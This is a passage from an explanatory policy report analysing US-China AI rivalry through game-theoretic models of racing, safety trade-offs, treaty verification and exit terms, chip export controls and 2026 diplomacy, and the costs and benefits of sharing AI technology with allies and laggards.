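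But with those payoffs, racing never does worse than restraint either. If the rival holds back, both choices yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice is not fixed, because racing gives the rival a reason to race too, while deterrence and cooperation can make it less likely to do so.

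Both arguments work only if officials believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more. In the invented example, however, a 10 per cent risk is not enough to make the leader prefer the agreement, because a race is still worth 68.4 to it and the agreement 58.8. The example values a disaster at zero, which may understate how bad extinction is, but the leader would have to value it below −120 before a 10 per cent risk changed its decision.

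President Trump appears to put the risk much lower. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that he has dismissed warnings of catastrophe from AI as a "hoax". A leading state that thinks a race is no riskier than an agreement would want 76 of the 120 in the example, while a laggard that thinks a race carries a 30 per cent risk would settle for about 31. The two could therefore still agree, on terms that preserved most of the leader's expected advantage. When beliefs about risk differ, the more worried side accepts worse terms. It is a more serious obstacle if both sides expect to win, though a large enough danger that both recognise would overcome that too.

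### When laggards cut corners

The risk of disaster also depends on how carefully each side works. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled two states deciding whether to use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it uses the technology before it knows how to make it safe.

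A simpler calculation with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Careful work carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and hasty work carries a 20 per cent risk. Winning is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0. Losing is worth 20 to a bitter rival and 80 to a mild one.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning, careful / hasty | Value of careful work | Value of hasty work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind a bitter rival | 2% / 5% | 20.5 | 19.2 |
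| Close behind a bitter rival | 10% / 40% | 26.6 | 41.6 |
| Close behind a mild rival | 10% / 40% | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| Level with a bitter rival | 50% / 60% | 57.0 | 54.4 |

Only a laggard close behind a bitter rival prefers to rush. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) is consistent with this. American officials would describe China's position in roughly these terms, which gives the United States, as the leader, an awkward choice. A loose freeze that the laggard half expects to collapse would keep it in the most dangerous row of the table. A ceiling that let the laggard catch up would make it more careful, but the leader would lose its lead.

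Making the technology safer does not always help. Stafford and colleagues find that when states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, a modest improvement in safety may lead them to start using those technologies, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine how much a small lead is worth. Each state in their model has some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety costs performance, so performance *k* equals capability minus safety. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

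e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal and a weaker state often wins. When *m* is high, the state with slightly better performance almost always does.

If two equally capable states are both at a safety level of 0.9, one that drops to 0.8 doubles its risk of disaster from 10 to 20 per cent. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to only 52.5 per cent if *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, but to 73 per cent if *m* is 10. For a state that regards losing as no better than disaster, staying at 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in either race. Dropping to 0.8 is worth 0.42 when *m* is 1 and 0.58 when *m* is 10, so the state lowers its safety level only in the more decisive race.

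They also find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Overall, public information about capabilities makes a race safer than private information does, except when the race is highly decisive. Inspections that reveal each side's progress could therefore backfire when governments expect a small lead to decide the outcome.

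### The reward for defecting first

Even a government that supports an agreement may worry that its rival will break it first. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting each AI chip with a secure processor to reduce the reward for cheating. The processor could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work.

They set the value of the agreement at 1 and treat losing a race as no better than a catastrophe, with both worth 0. The agreement is stable when

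U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the risk of catastrophe in a race, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps that chance near one half, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

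The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the ceiling falls from 0.74 to about 0.56, and a small head start would be enough to tempt a state to cheat. The ceiling returns to 0.75 only when the risk of catastrophe reaches about 33 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than to a rogue AI, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting than their formula implies.

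Processors that block forbidden work may be no safer than processors that only report it. If one government secretly finds a way around the block, it can race ahead while its rival remains restricted. With reporting alone, either side can leave the agreement at any moment, so neither gets far ahead unless the technology moves so fast that a few hours' head start would be enough to win. A growing stock of chips also shortens the response time, as Gan points out, so a pause that was safe in its first year may not be safe in its third.

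The same formula applies to the decision to join an agreement, except that the leader has better odds of winning. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, for whom winning is worth 1.5, should join only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is above one in six. Perfect verification would not change that threshold, because this leader is not worried about cheating.

Such a leader might offer a narrower promise. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting far ahead in AI. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps advancing but promises not to threaten other states' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Leaders would much prefer the second. Laggards have reason to refuse it, because nobody can yet list the inventions that might defeat a deterrent, and by the time those appear the laggard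 will have little leverage. The same commitment problem gives laggards a reason to demand a limit early.

### A treaty and its exits

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would apply these ideas. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could check the other through its own intelligence agencies as well as inspectors. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips until reliable monitoring devices existed.

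Under the draft treaty, people could go on using today's AI, so the United States would keep its better models and larger stock of chips. But the United States and China would face the same cap on new training runs and the same research bans, possibly for decades. That would give China time to build up to whatever the treaty allows, and the United States would lose its lead. Scher and colleagues think avoiding extinction is worth that loss, but an official who puts the risk of extinction near zero would see no benefit to justify it.

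Other countries limit what the United States and China can achieve without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The United States and China would then both worry about relative gains, because outsiders could overtake them.

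How an agreement ends matters almost as much as what it forbids, because a state may accept a limit for three years that it would refuse for thirty. Finke examined the exit terms of past treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the main nuclear agreements, and found that they mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. None of the treaties listed conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

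For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A state could withdraw sooner in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members should have time to respond before its data centre was running. Four months is in the shortest third of notice periods across 86 agreements that other researchers had compared. The naval treaty required two years' notice, but a battleship took longer than that to build.

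Each way of ending a limit favours some countries over others. If every member has to consent to raising the cap, a member that is behind can refuse until it catches up. If the cap rises on a fixed date, companies can prepare for it, and the country with the most idle chips gains most on the first day. Finke suggests that an expert council might decide when the risk has fallen, but notes that governments could disagree with it and see its decisions as a loss of sovereignty.

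### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The actual negotiations in 2026 were far from any of this. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The two leaders also agreed that month to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

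At the White House in September, Xi Jinping said that the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House fact sheet announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. It did not make clear which incidents would count. China's foreign ministry confirmed both measures. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

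On the same visit, Trump ruled out an AI slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was "leading China by a lot", and that he intended to keep that lead. He put the lead at a year or more, well above most published estimates.

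In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

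The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. By early December, neither government had announced a limit on the AI it would develop.

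### What the objections reveal

Few heads of government are likely to state a relative-gains concern more clearly than Trump did in September. He objected to slowing AI development because it would reduce the US lead. He did not mention cheating, so even perfect verification would not answer his objection.

Protecting the American lead may not have been Trump's only reason for refusing limits. A freeze would preserve that lead, so an official who cared only about staying ahead should be willing to discuss one, unless he expected the lead to grow. Trump instead rejected controls of any form and called the technology "almost completely good". This objection concerns absolute gains, because a freeze would deprive the United States of future benefits from AI even if China gained nothing. He may well hold both views, and either would lead him to refuse limits.

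China's position is also hard to interpret. Its support for human control could reflect fear of accidents or a lagging country's wish to slow the leader down. Proposing a cap that bound Chinese companies as tightly as American ones would be better evidence of fear, because China would also have to give something up. Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations, where the United States is one member among many, and doing so would weaken American influence however dangerous AI is.

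The United States and China also suspect each other of seeking talks for advantage. Trump says China wants to stop American progress. Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the September talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). If both governments believe these claims, they are like the two optimists in the invented example, who cannot find a split that satisfies them both.

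The measures the two countries did agree on would hardly change their relative strength. A warning about a runaway AI agent helps both, and neither can easily use it to gain power over the other. Governments concerned about relative gains would choose measures of this kind, but so would governments with doubts about verification, because an incident channel needs very little checking. The two governments made the promise on military decisions even though it would be extremely hard to verify. But it was unwritten and vague enough to commit them to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of whether they trust each other to keep a promise that matters.

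### Companies' calls to pace development

Some of the strongest calls to slow AI development come from the companies developing it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would be good for society but would need coordination. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that more time would be better but said the obstacle was that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar speed. He proposed ending chip sales to China. That would leave the competition between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident they could work it out.

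Amodei's plan is to use the American lead over China to make time for safety work. A leader seven months ahead can spend up to seven months on safety before its rival catches up. The plan does not need China's agreement, so it avoids the problem of verifying Chinese restraint. But China would have to trust an American industry that is trying to hold it back, and by Stafford and colleagues' reasoning, a hostile rival that is still close behind may respond by taking more risks.

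Companies have commercial reasons to favour some limits over others. A leading developer loses less from a freeze than one trying to catch up, and a ban on chip sales to China costs Anthropic much less than it costs Nvidia. Calls for caution may not propose any limit. In a November essay, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the default path and build technology that gives people more autonomy. The congresswoman Yassamin Ansari reposted the essay and went much further, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

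## Why states resist sharing AI access

A government that refuses to limit its own AI could still let other countries use it. It can lose little directly by sharing, since a method keeps working for its inventor after others learn it. The larger loss is to its security. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes, so a country that grows richer by using it can also arm itself better.

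### When a leader gains by sharing

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this choice with a technology leader and a laggard of equal size. The leader first decides whether to offer its dual-use technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Each country then divides everything it can produce with its technology between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each keeps its own consumer goods. If conflict breaks out, the two countries' consumer goods are pooled, and each country gets a share equal to its share of the arms.

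Both countries care only about what they expect to consume. If peace were certain, neither would buy arms, and the leader would have no reason to block a transfer. When conflict is possible, a transfer lets the laggard make more goods, some of which the leader may capture, but it also leads both countries to buy more arms.

Suppose conflict is certain, the leader has resources of 10, and the laggard has resources of R. If R is less than a third of the leader's resources, the laggard spends everything on arms and the leader ends up with (√(10 + R) − √R)². If R is above that level, the two countries buy equal amounts of arms and the leader ends up with (10 + R)/4.

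| Laggard's resources | Leader's arms | Laggard's arms | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 1 | 5.37 | 2.32 | 7.68 |
| 2 | 2.90 | 2 | 4.20 | 2.90 | 7.10 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A full transfer raises the laggard's resources to 10 and leaves the leader with a payoff of 5. The leader blocks the transfer if the laggard starts with resources below 1.25 and allows it if the laggard starts with more. For example, the transfer would lower the leader's payoff from 5.37 if the laggard started at 1, but raise it from 4.20 if the laggard started at 2.

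Partial transfers are less attractive to the leader. Raising the laggard from 2 to 5 would increase the combined payoff from 7.10 to 7.50, but the leader's payoff would fall to 3.75. The leader would agree only if the transfer raised the laggard above about 6.8. A small transfer to a very poor laggard even lowers the combined payoff, because the laggard spends the whole improvement on arms.

Camacho and colleagues conclude that a leader is more likely to block a transfer when the technological gap is larger, when peace is less likely, and when the laggard is less able to absorb the technology. With an even chance of peace, the leader in the example, whose technology level is 10, would block a full transfer only to a laggard whose level is below about 0.5. A laggard at 2 that could master only 60 per cent of the leader's technology would reach 6, which is too low for the leader to agree to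 the transfer. The poorest laggards may therefore stay poor, which Camacho and colleagues call a low-technology trap.

The laggard at 1 would gain 2.68 from the full transfer that the leader blocks, while the leader would lose only 0.37. The laggard could easily compensate the leader, but only with goods it can't make until it has the technology. The commitment problem arises again here, because by then the laggard would be as well armed as the leader and would have little reason to hand over the goods.

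The leader in this model doesn't mind if the laggard gains more. It accepts a deal in which it gains 0.80 and the laggard at 2 gains 2.10. An official using Grieco's formula would refuse that deal at any k above about 0.61.

Applied literally to the United States and China, the model implies that the leader should share everything with a close laggard. If the laggard is at 9, full sharing raises the leader's payoff from 4.75 to 5. Lieshout's argument that states are most sensitive to relative gains when nearly equal implies the opposite. The model produces its result partly because two near-equals already buy the same amount of arms, and neither can turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. An American official who thinks a small lead in AI could decide a conflict would reject that last premise. Camacho and colleagues also find that if the returns to producing consumer goods diminish strongly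 enough, the leader can lose from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however close the two are.

### The evidence from patents

To test the model, Camacho and colleagues used the number of patents that inventors from one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018. They classified the top half of countries by patents as leaders and the rest as laggards, and used sanctions as a sign of potential conflict.

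Sanctions alone had no clear effect on patent flows. But when a leader and a laggard were under sanctions, doubling the gap between them is estimated to reduce the flow by about 6 per cent (a coefficient of −0.096), other things being equal. Doubling the laggard's own patenting, a proxy for its ability to absorb technology, is estimated to raise the flow by about 17 per cent (0.232), again with other things equal. Both estimates are statistically significant.

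These results fit the model, but they are indirect evidence about governments. A company usually takes out a foreign patent to stop others from copying its invention, and the data do not separate dual-use technology from other technology. When Camacho and colleagues compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries, the estimate for absorption was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Using strategic rivalries instead of sanctions left them with only 75 usable observations, so the test provides little evidence about pairs like the United States and China.

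### What a supplier can take back

An AI supplier's choice of what to share affects how easily a rival can turn the access into power and whether the supplier can withdraw it later. The table compares the main forms of sharing that Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe in GovAI's full report on sharing the benefits of AI.

| Form of access | How a rival could convert it into power | What the supplier can withdraw |
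|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | Quickly, but only for uses that the supplier allows or fails to notice | All future use |
| Model weights | Quickly and in private, with freedom to modify the model | Nothing |
| Rented chips | By training or running its own models | Future use, but not the models already trained |
| Purchased chips | In the same way, with less supervision | Later deliveries and technical support |
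| Research results | By improving many later models, if it has the chips and engineers | Nothing |
| Money | Slowly, but by buying almost anything, including arms | Future payments |

Hosted access is the easiest to control because the supplier can limit what customers ask a model to do, watch for misuse and close accounts. A customer can still copy some of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

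The danger also depends on what the recipient already has. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips are of limited use without engineers, data and electricity. A thousand chips might go unused in a poor country but be used immediately in China, which has plenty of engineers and power stations but is short of advanced chips. This helps explain why the American-Chinese dispute centres on chips. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing technology can bring a state that is behind close enough to compete in a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

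Giving money is less likely than other kinds of sharing to change who leads in AI, but governments are reluctant to do that too. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries met the United Nations target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. Most possible recipients threaten nobody, so relative gains explain little of this reluctance. Governments hold back because voters prefer to spend the money at home.

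### Which safety research rivals can share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation but do not make the weapon more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

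AI safety research is hard to separate from research that makes systems more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as a safety technique, but it also made models more useful. A country that shared such a method would therefore also be helping other countries build better models.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for the risk that cooperation will advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival more than the state itself, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judge that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

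Verification researchers look for ways to check another party's claims, such as how much compute it used in a training run. These methods need not improve anyone's model. But inspectors may learn how a data centre is secured, and a rival that helps design the checking system could hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

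Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting accidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly contain what all sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. Governments still compete over them, because a country whose methods become the international standard can gain a commercial advantage.

Shared infrastructure, such as a cluster of chips for safety experiments, carries more risk because a country could also use it to build dangerous models. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, carry a less obvious risk because they can reveal ways to improve it. To find out whether a model can help design a weapon, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built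 the instruction into their products. A good test also lets anyone trying to build a dangerous system measure their progress.

These are judgments about kinds of research, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each kind. Some of the safest things to share may be of little value. Work on verification is more promising, because it gives neither side a better model but could make a limit on AI enforceable. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to measure nuclear tests for a similar reason.

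The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November is one of the easier kinds of cooperation if officials discuss procedures and keep the tests themselves secret. Researchers have cooperated more than governments have. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country.

### From the largest possible lead to licensed sales

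In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That is a relative goal, because a trade that advanced the United States and a rival equally would not increase the lead.

In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in October 2023. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, called the chips "critical for military advantage". The official argument was therefore that China could convert access to chips into military power, and it did not depend on how much money Chinese companies would make.

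Officials under President Trump began to argue that some chip sales would help preserve America's lead. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended sales of the H20 chip to China, saying the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the conditions that followed in January 2026. Exporters could send China and Macau no more than half as many chips as they shipped to US customers. Independent laboratories had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the United States on the way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff. The cap works like the ratios in the Washington Naval Treaty, because China's allowance depends on what American customers receive.

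Supporters of selling chips to China argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for them, which makes it harder to switch. Chinese chipmakers then lose customers whose money would have paid for better chips. Supporters add that the United States earns the revenue and can still stop deliveries in a crisis. Jensen Huang argued as Nvidia's chief executive that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. As the earlier chip-sale example showed, even an official with a high k should approve a sale if China could otherwise get most of the benefit from its own chips.

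Dependence on imported chips gives the seller power only if the seller might cut off supply. But if China expects a cut-off, it has reason to build its own chips even while it buys American ones, and it can use the imports to train models. The sales then strengthen China's AI without delaying its chip industry much.

Beijing's conduct in 2026 suggests that it saw this danger. In July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing let in limited numbers while Chinese-made chips were taking over the market (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each buyer's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

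By November, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which were two generations behind its best, were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restrictions on imports to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

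### The rule on rented chips

Two days earlier, BIS (2026) had announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits by renting American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H200s.

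The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also applies when someone else uses the rented chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Companies that already rent out more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The decision to allow sales of H200s while restricting rentals is easier to understand if Chinese companies were renting newer chips than they could buy, in data centres that American officials could not easily inspect. Renting does offer some control, because the owner can switch off a rented chip in a crisis, while Nvidia can't recall one it has sold. But cutting off access doesn't take away any model the customer has already trained.

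American officials did not all agree on the rule. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and WilmerHale takes this statement as a sign of a split within the government. Inferring a single American value of k from the policy is therefore risky.

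### Access for allies

American chip rules have partly matched Grieco's expectation that relative gains matter least between countries confident they will never fight each other. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited exports to most of the world but exempted 18 close partners. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, and a November rule formally cancelled it.

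The November rule also requires licences for certain exports of advanced chips and equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United States is unlikely to fear that Thailand, a treaty ally, will use AI to coerce it, but a data centre in Thailand can serve Chinese customers. Concern about one rival can therefore limit what a leading state shares with friendly countries, especially those that also trade with the rival.

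Allies may also want to use models that companies have withheld from general release. Anthropic gave large American companies early access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. A German or Japanese bank may run the same software as an American bank, but without access it could learn of a flaw only after its American competitors had protected themselves.

The United States would gain from better-protected allies, because attacks spread across borders and American companies depend on foreign suppliers. The main drawback is the risk of a leak. If each organisation with access has a 1 per cent chance of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 12 per cent with 13 organisations and 39 per cent with 50. A leading state might therefore refuse some allies access even if it did not care how its gains compared with theirs. Relative gains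 become a plausible explanation if the state gives access to its own companies but not to equally careful foreign competitors, though it may only want to protect its own companies' profits.

Leading states also have reasons to share AI access with allies. Japan and the Netherlands help the United States enforce its controls on chipmaking equipment, and Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to offer AI access in return for such support. But early American funding for such access was very small. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

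### What China offers

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese companies have given away more than their American competitors. A company that is behind can gain from publishing a model's weights, even though it can't take them back. Its best model earns less than the leader's, so it gives up less income by giving it away. Free models also take customers from American companies and encourage developers abroad to build on Chinese technology. American companies can download the weights too, but they already have better models.

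The Chinese government presents sharing as a principle of its foreign policy. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it promised poorer countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Such a body could give poorer countries access they would otherwise lack. It would also give China influence over technical standards and more friends in disputes with Washington, so China can be generous and still care strongly about relative gains. By Snidal's reasoning, a state with one main rival can gain on it by cooperating freely with everybody else.

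Open weights are safer for a recipient country to rely on than a hosted model because nobody in Beijing or Washington can switch off a copy that runs on the country's own computers. Sharing weights is dangerous for the supplier for the same reason. Recipients still need chips to run the model, and they have no guarantee that the company will publish the next one.

### Why recipients may refuse

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the danger of dependence. A foreign hosted model is worth 10 to a country, and a weaker model of its own would be worth 4. If the country builds its hospitals and ministries around the foreign model and the supplier then cuts it off, it loses 30. With a probability *p* of a cut-off, the foreign model is worth

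10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

The country should choose its own model if it puts the risk of losing access to the foreign one above 15 per cent. Before adopting the foreign model, it would give up at most 6 to have it, but afterwards it would give up as much as 40 to avoid losing it. The commercial service therefore gives the supplier bargaining power, which it could use without ever cutting anyone off.

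Dennis and colleagues note the same problem with promises of aid. A country that plans around shared AI can end up worse off than before if the supplier breaks its promise. Conditions on the aid can have a similar effect, for example if they require the recipient to use the supplier's cloud service or forbid it from developing a competing model.

A lagging state may refuse even technology that has no military use. In one version of the model by Camacho and colleagues, the technology improves only civilian production. The leader always wants to share it, because a laggard with more productive factories has less reason to spend on arms. The laggard may refuse because, if it accepted, it would arm less while the leader armed more.

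### The proposal for a multinational partnership

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle-sized economies may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid American and Chinese AI, but that relying on it makes them dependent on suppliers who can restrict their access, take their data or raise prices.

In their view, open models only partly solve this problem. These models trail the best closed ones, some licences forbid military use, and governments may stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. A national model would give a country more control, but each country would have to pay for the same research separately.

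Abecassis and colleagues propose that these "bridge powers" build frontier models together, as European countries did with aircraft at Airbus. They project that the largest computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028. Ten countries sharing that equally would pay about $2 billion each. Training costs do not rise with the number of countries that use the model, so each new member reduces what the others pay.

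The partners would start far behind the United States in computing power. In October 2025 the other G7 countries had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the European Union plans five new centres with at least 100,000 chips each, and that clever methods can make up some of the difference. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who have already moved to American companies and would need a strong reason to return.

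A partnership would reduce dependence on foreign models more than on foreign chips. Most of its chips would probably still come from American designers, and the US government could refuse to license their export. The partners would have some leverage if they included the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

Relative gains could also cause trouble among the members. The country that hosts the main data centre would get the jobs and the engineers, and could cut the others off if the partnership broke down. France, Germany or Japan might therefore worry about depending on one another, as each now worries about depending on the United States. Spreading the chips over several countries would reduce that risk but make large models harder to train. Each member could instead keep a copy of the finished weights, which would protect its access to the current model but not to its successor.

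## Trading restraint for access

A leader that will not stop developing AI may still be able to strike a deal with a laggard that fears depending on the leader. In a restraint-for-access bargain, the laggard gives up a dangerous line of development and the leader shares other technology in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, model when two rivals would keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

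### How the bargain works

Each of the two states has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. If the leader has A₁ discoveries and the laggard has A₂, the leader earns this much in each period:

αA₂/2 + α(A₁ − A₂)

The laggard earns αA₂/2, where α is the total value of one discovery per period. The states split the value of what both know, and the leader keeps the full value of what only it knows, so the leader loses half of a discovery's value by sharing it.

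In each period a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. The research may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier might be the breakthrough that Stafford and Trager call transformative AI. In every later period, the first state to reach it receives a prize and the other suffers a loss, and neither makes any further moves. As in Powell's model, both states care only about their own payoffs.

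Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap stays constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first and suffers fewer accidents. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but its knowledge grows about as fast as if it had done the research itself, and the leader has already tested the discoveries it shares.

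### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In Stafford and Trager's main example, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time and causes failures that lower each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and one frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. States give each period 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. The chances of winning in the table follow from these numbers, and the last two columns are Stafford and Trager's results.

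| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps the bargain? | Leader keeps the bargain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

The laggard saves 1.25 per period on research and its own failures by staying out of the race. If it is only one discovery behind, it prefers to race for a one in three chance of turning a loss of 4 into a gain of 1. If it is two behind, it prefers the saving. The leader could earn an extra 0.45 per period by keeping a discovery to itself, for as long as the laggard lacked it. With a lead of three, the leader is so likely to win a race that it takes the extra income.

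Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it depends on high stakes. If losing the race means a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would stand aside whatever the gap, but the leader would never share, because it has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, by giving the leader a reason to share in exchange for certainty.

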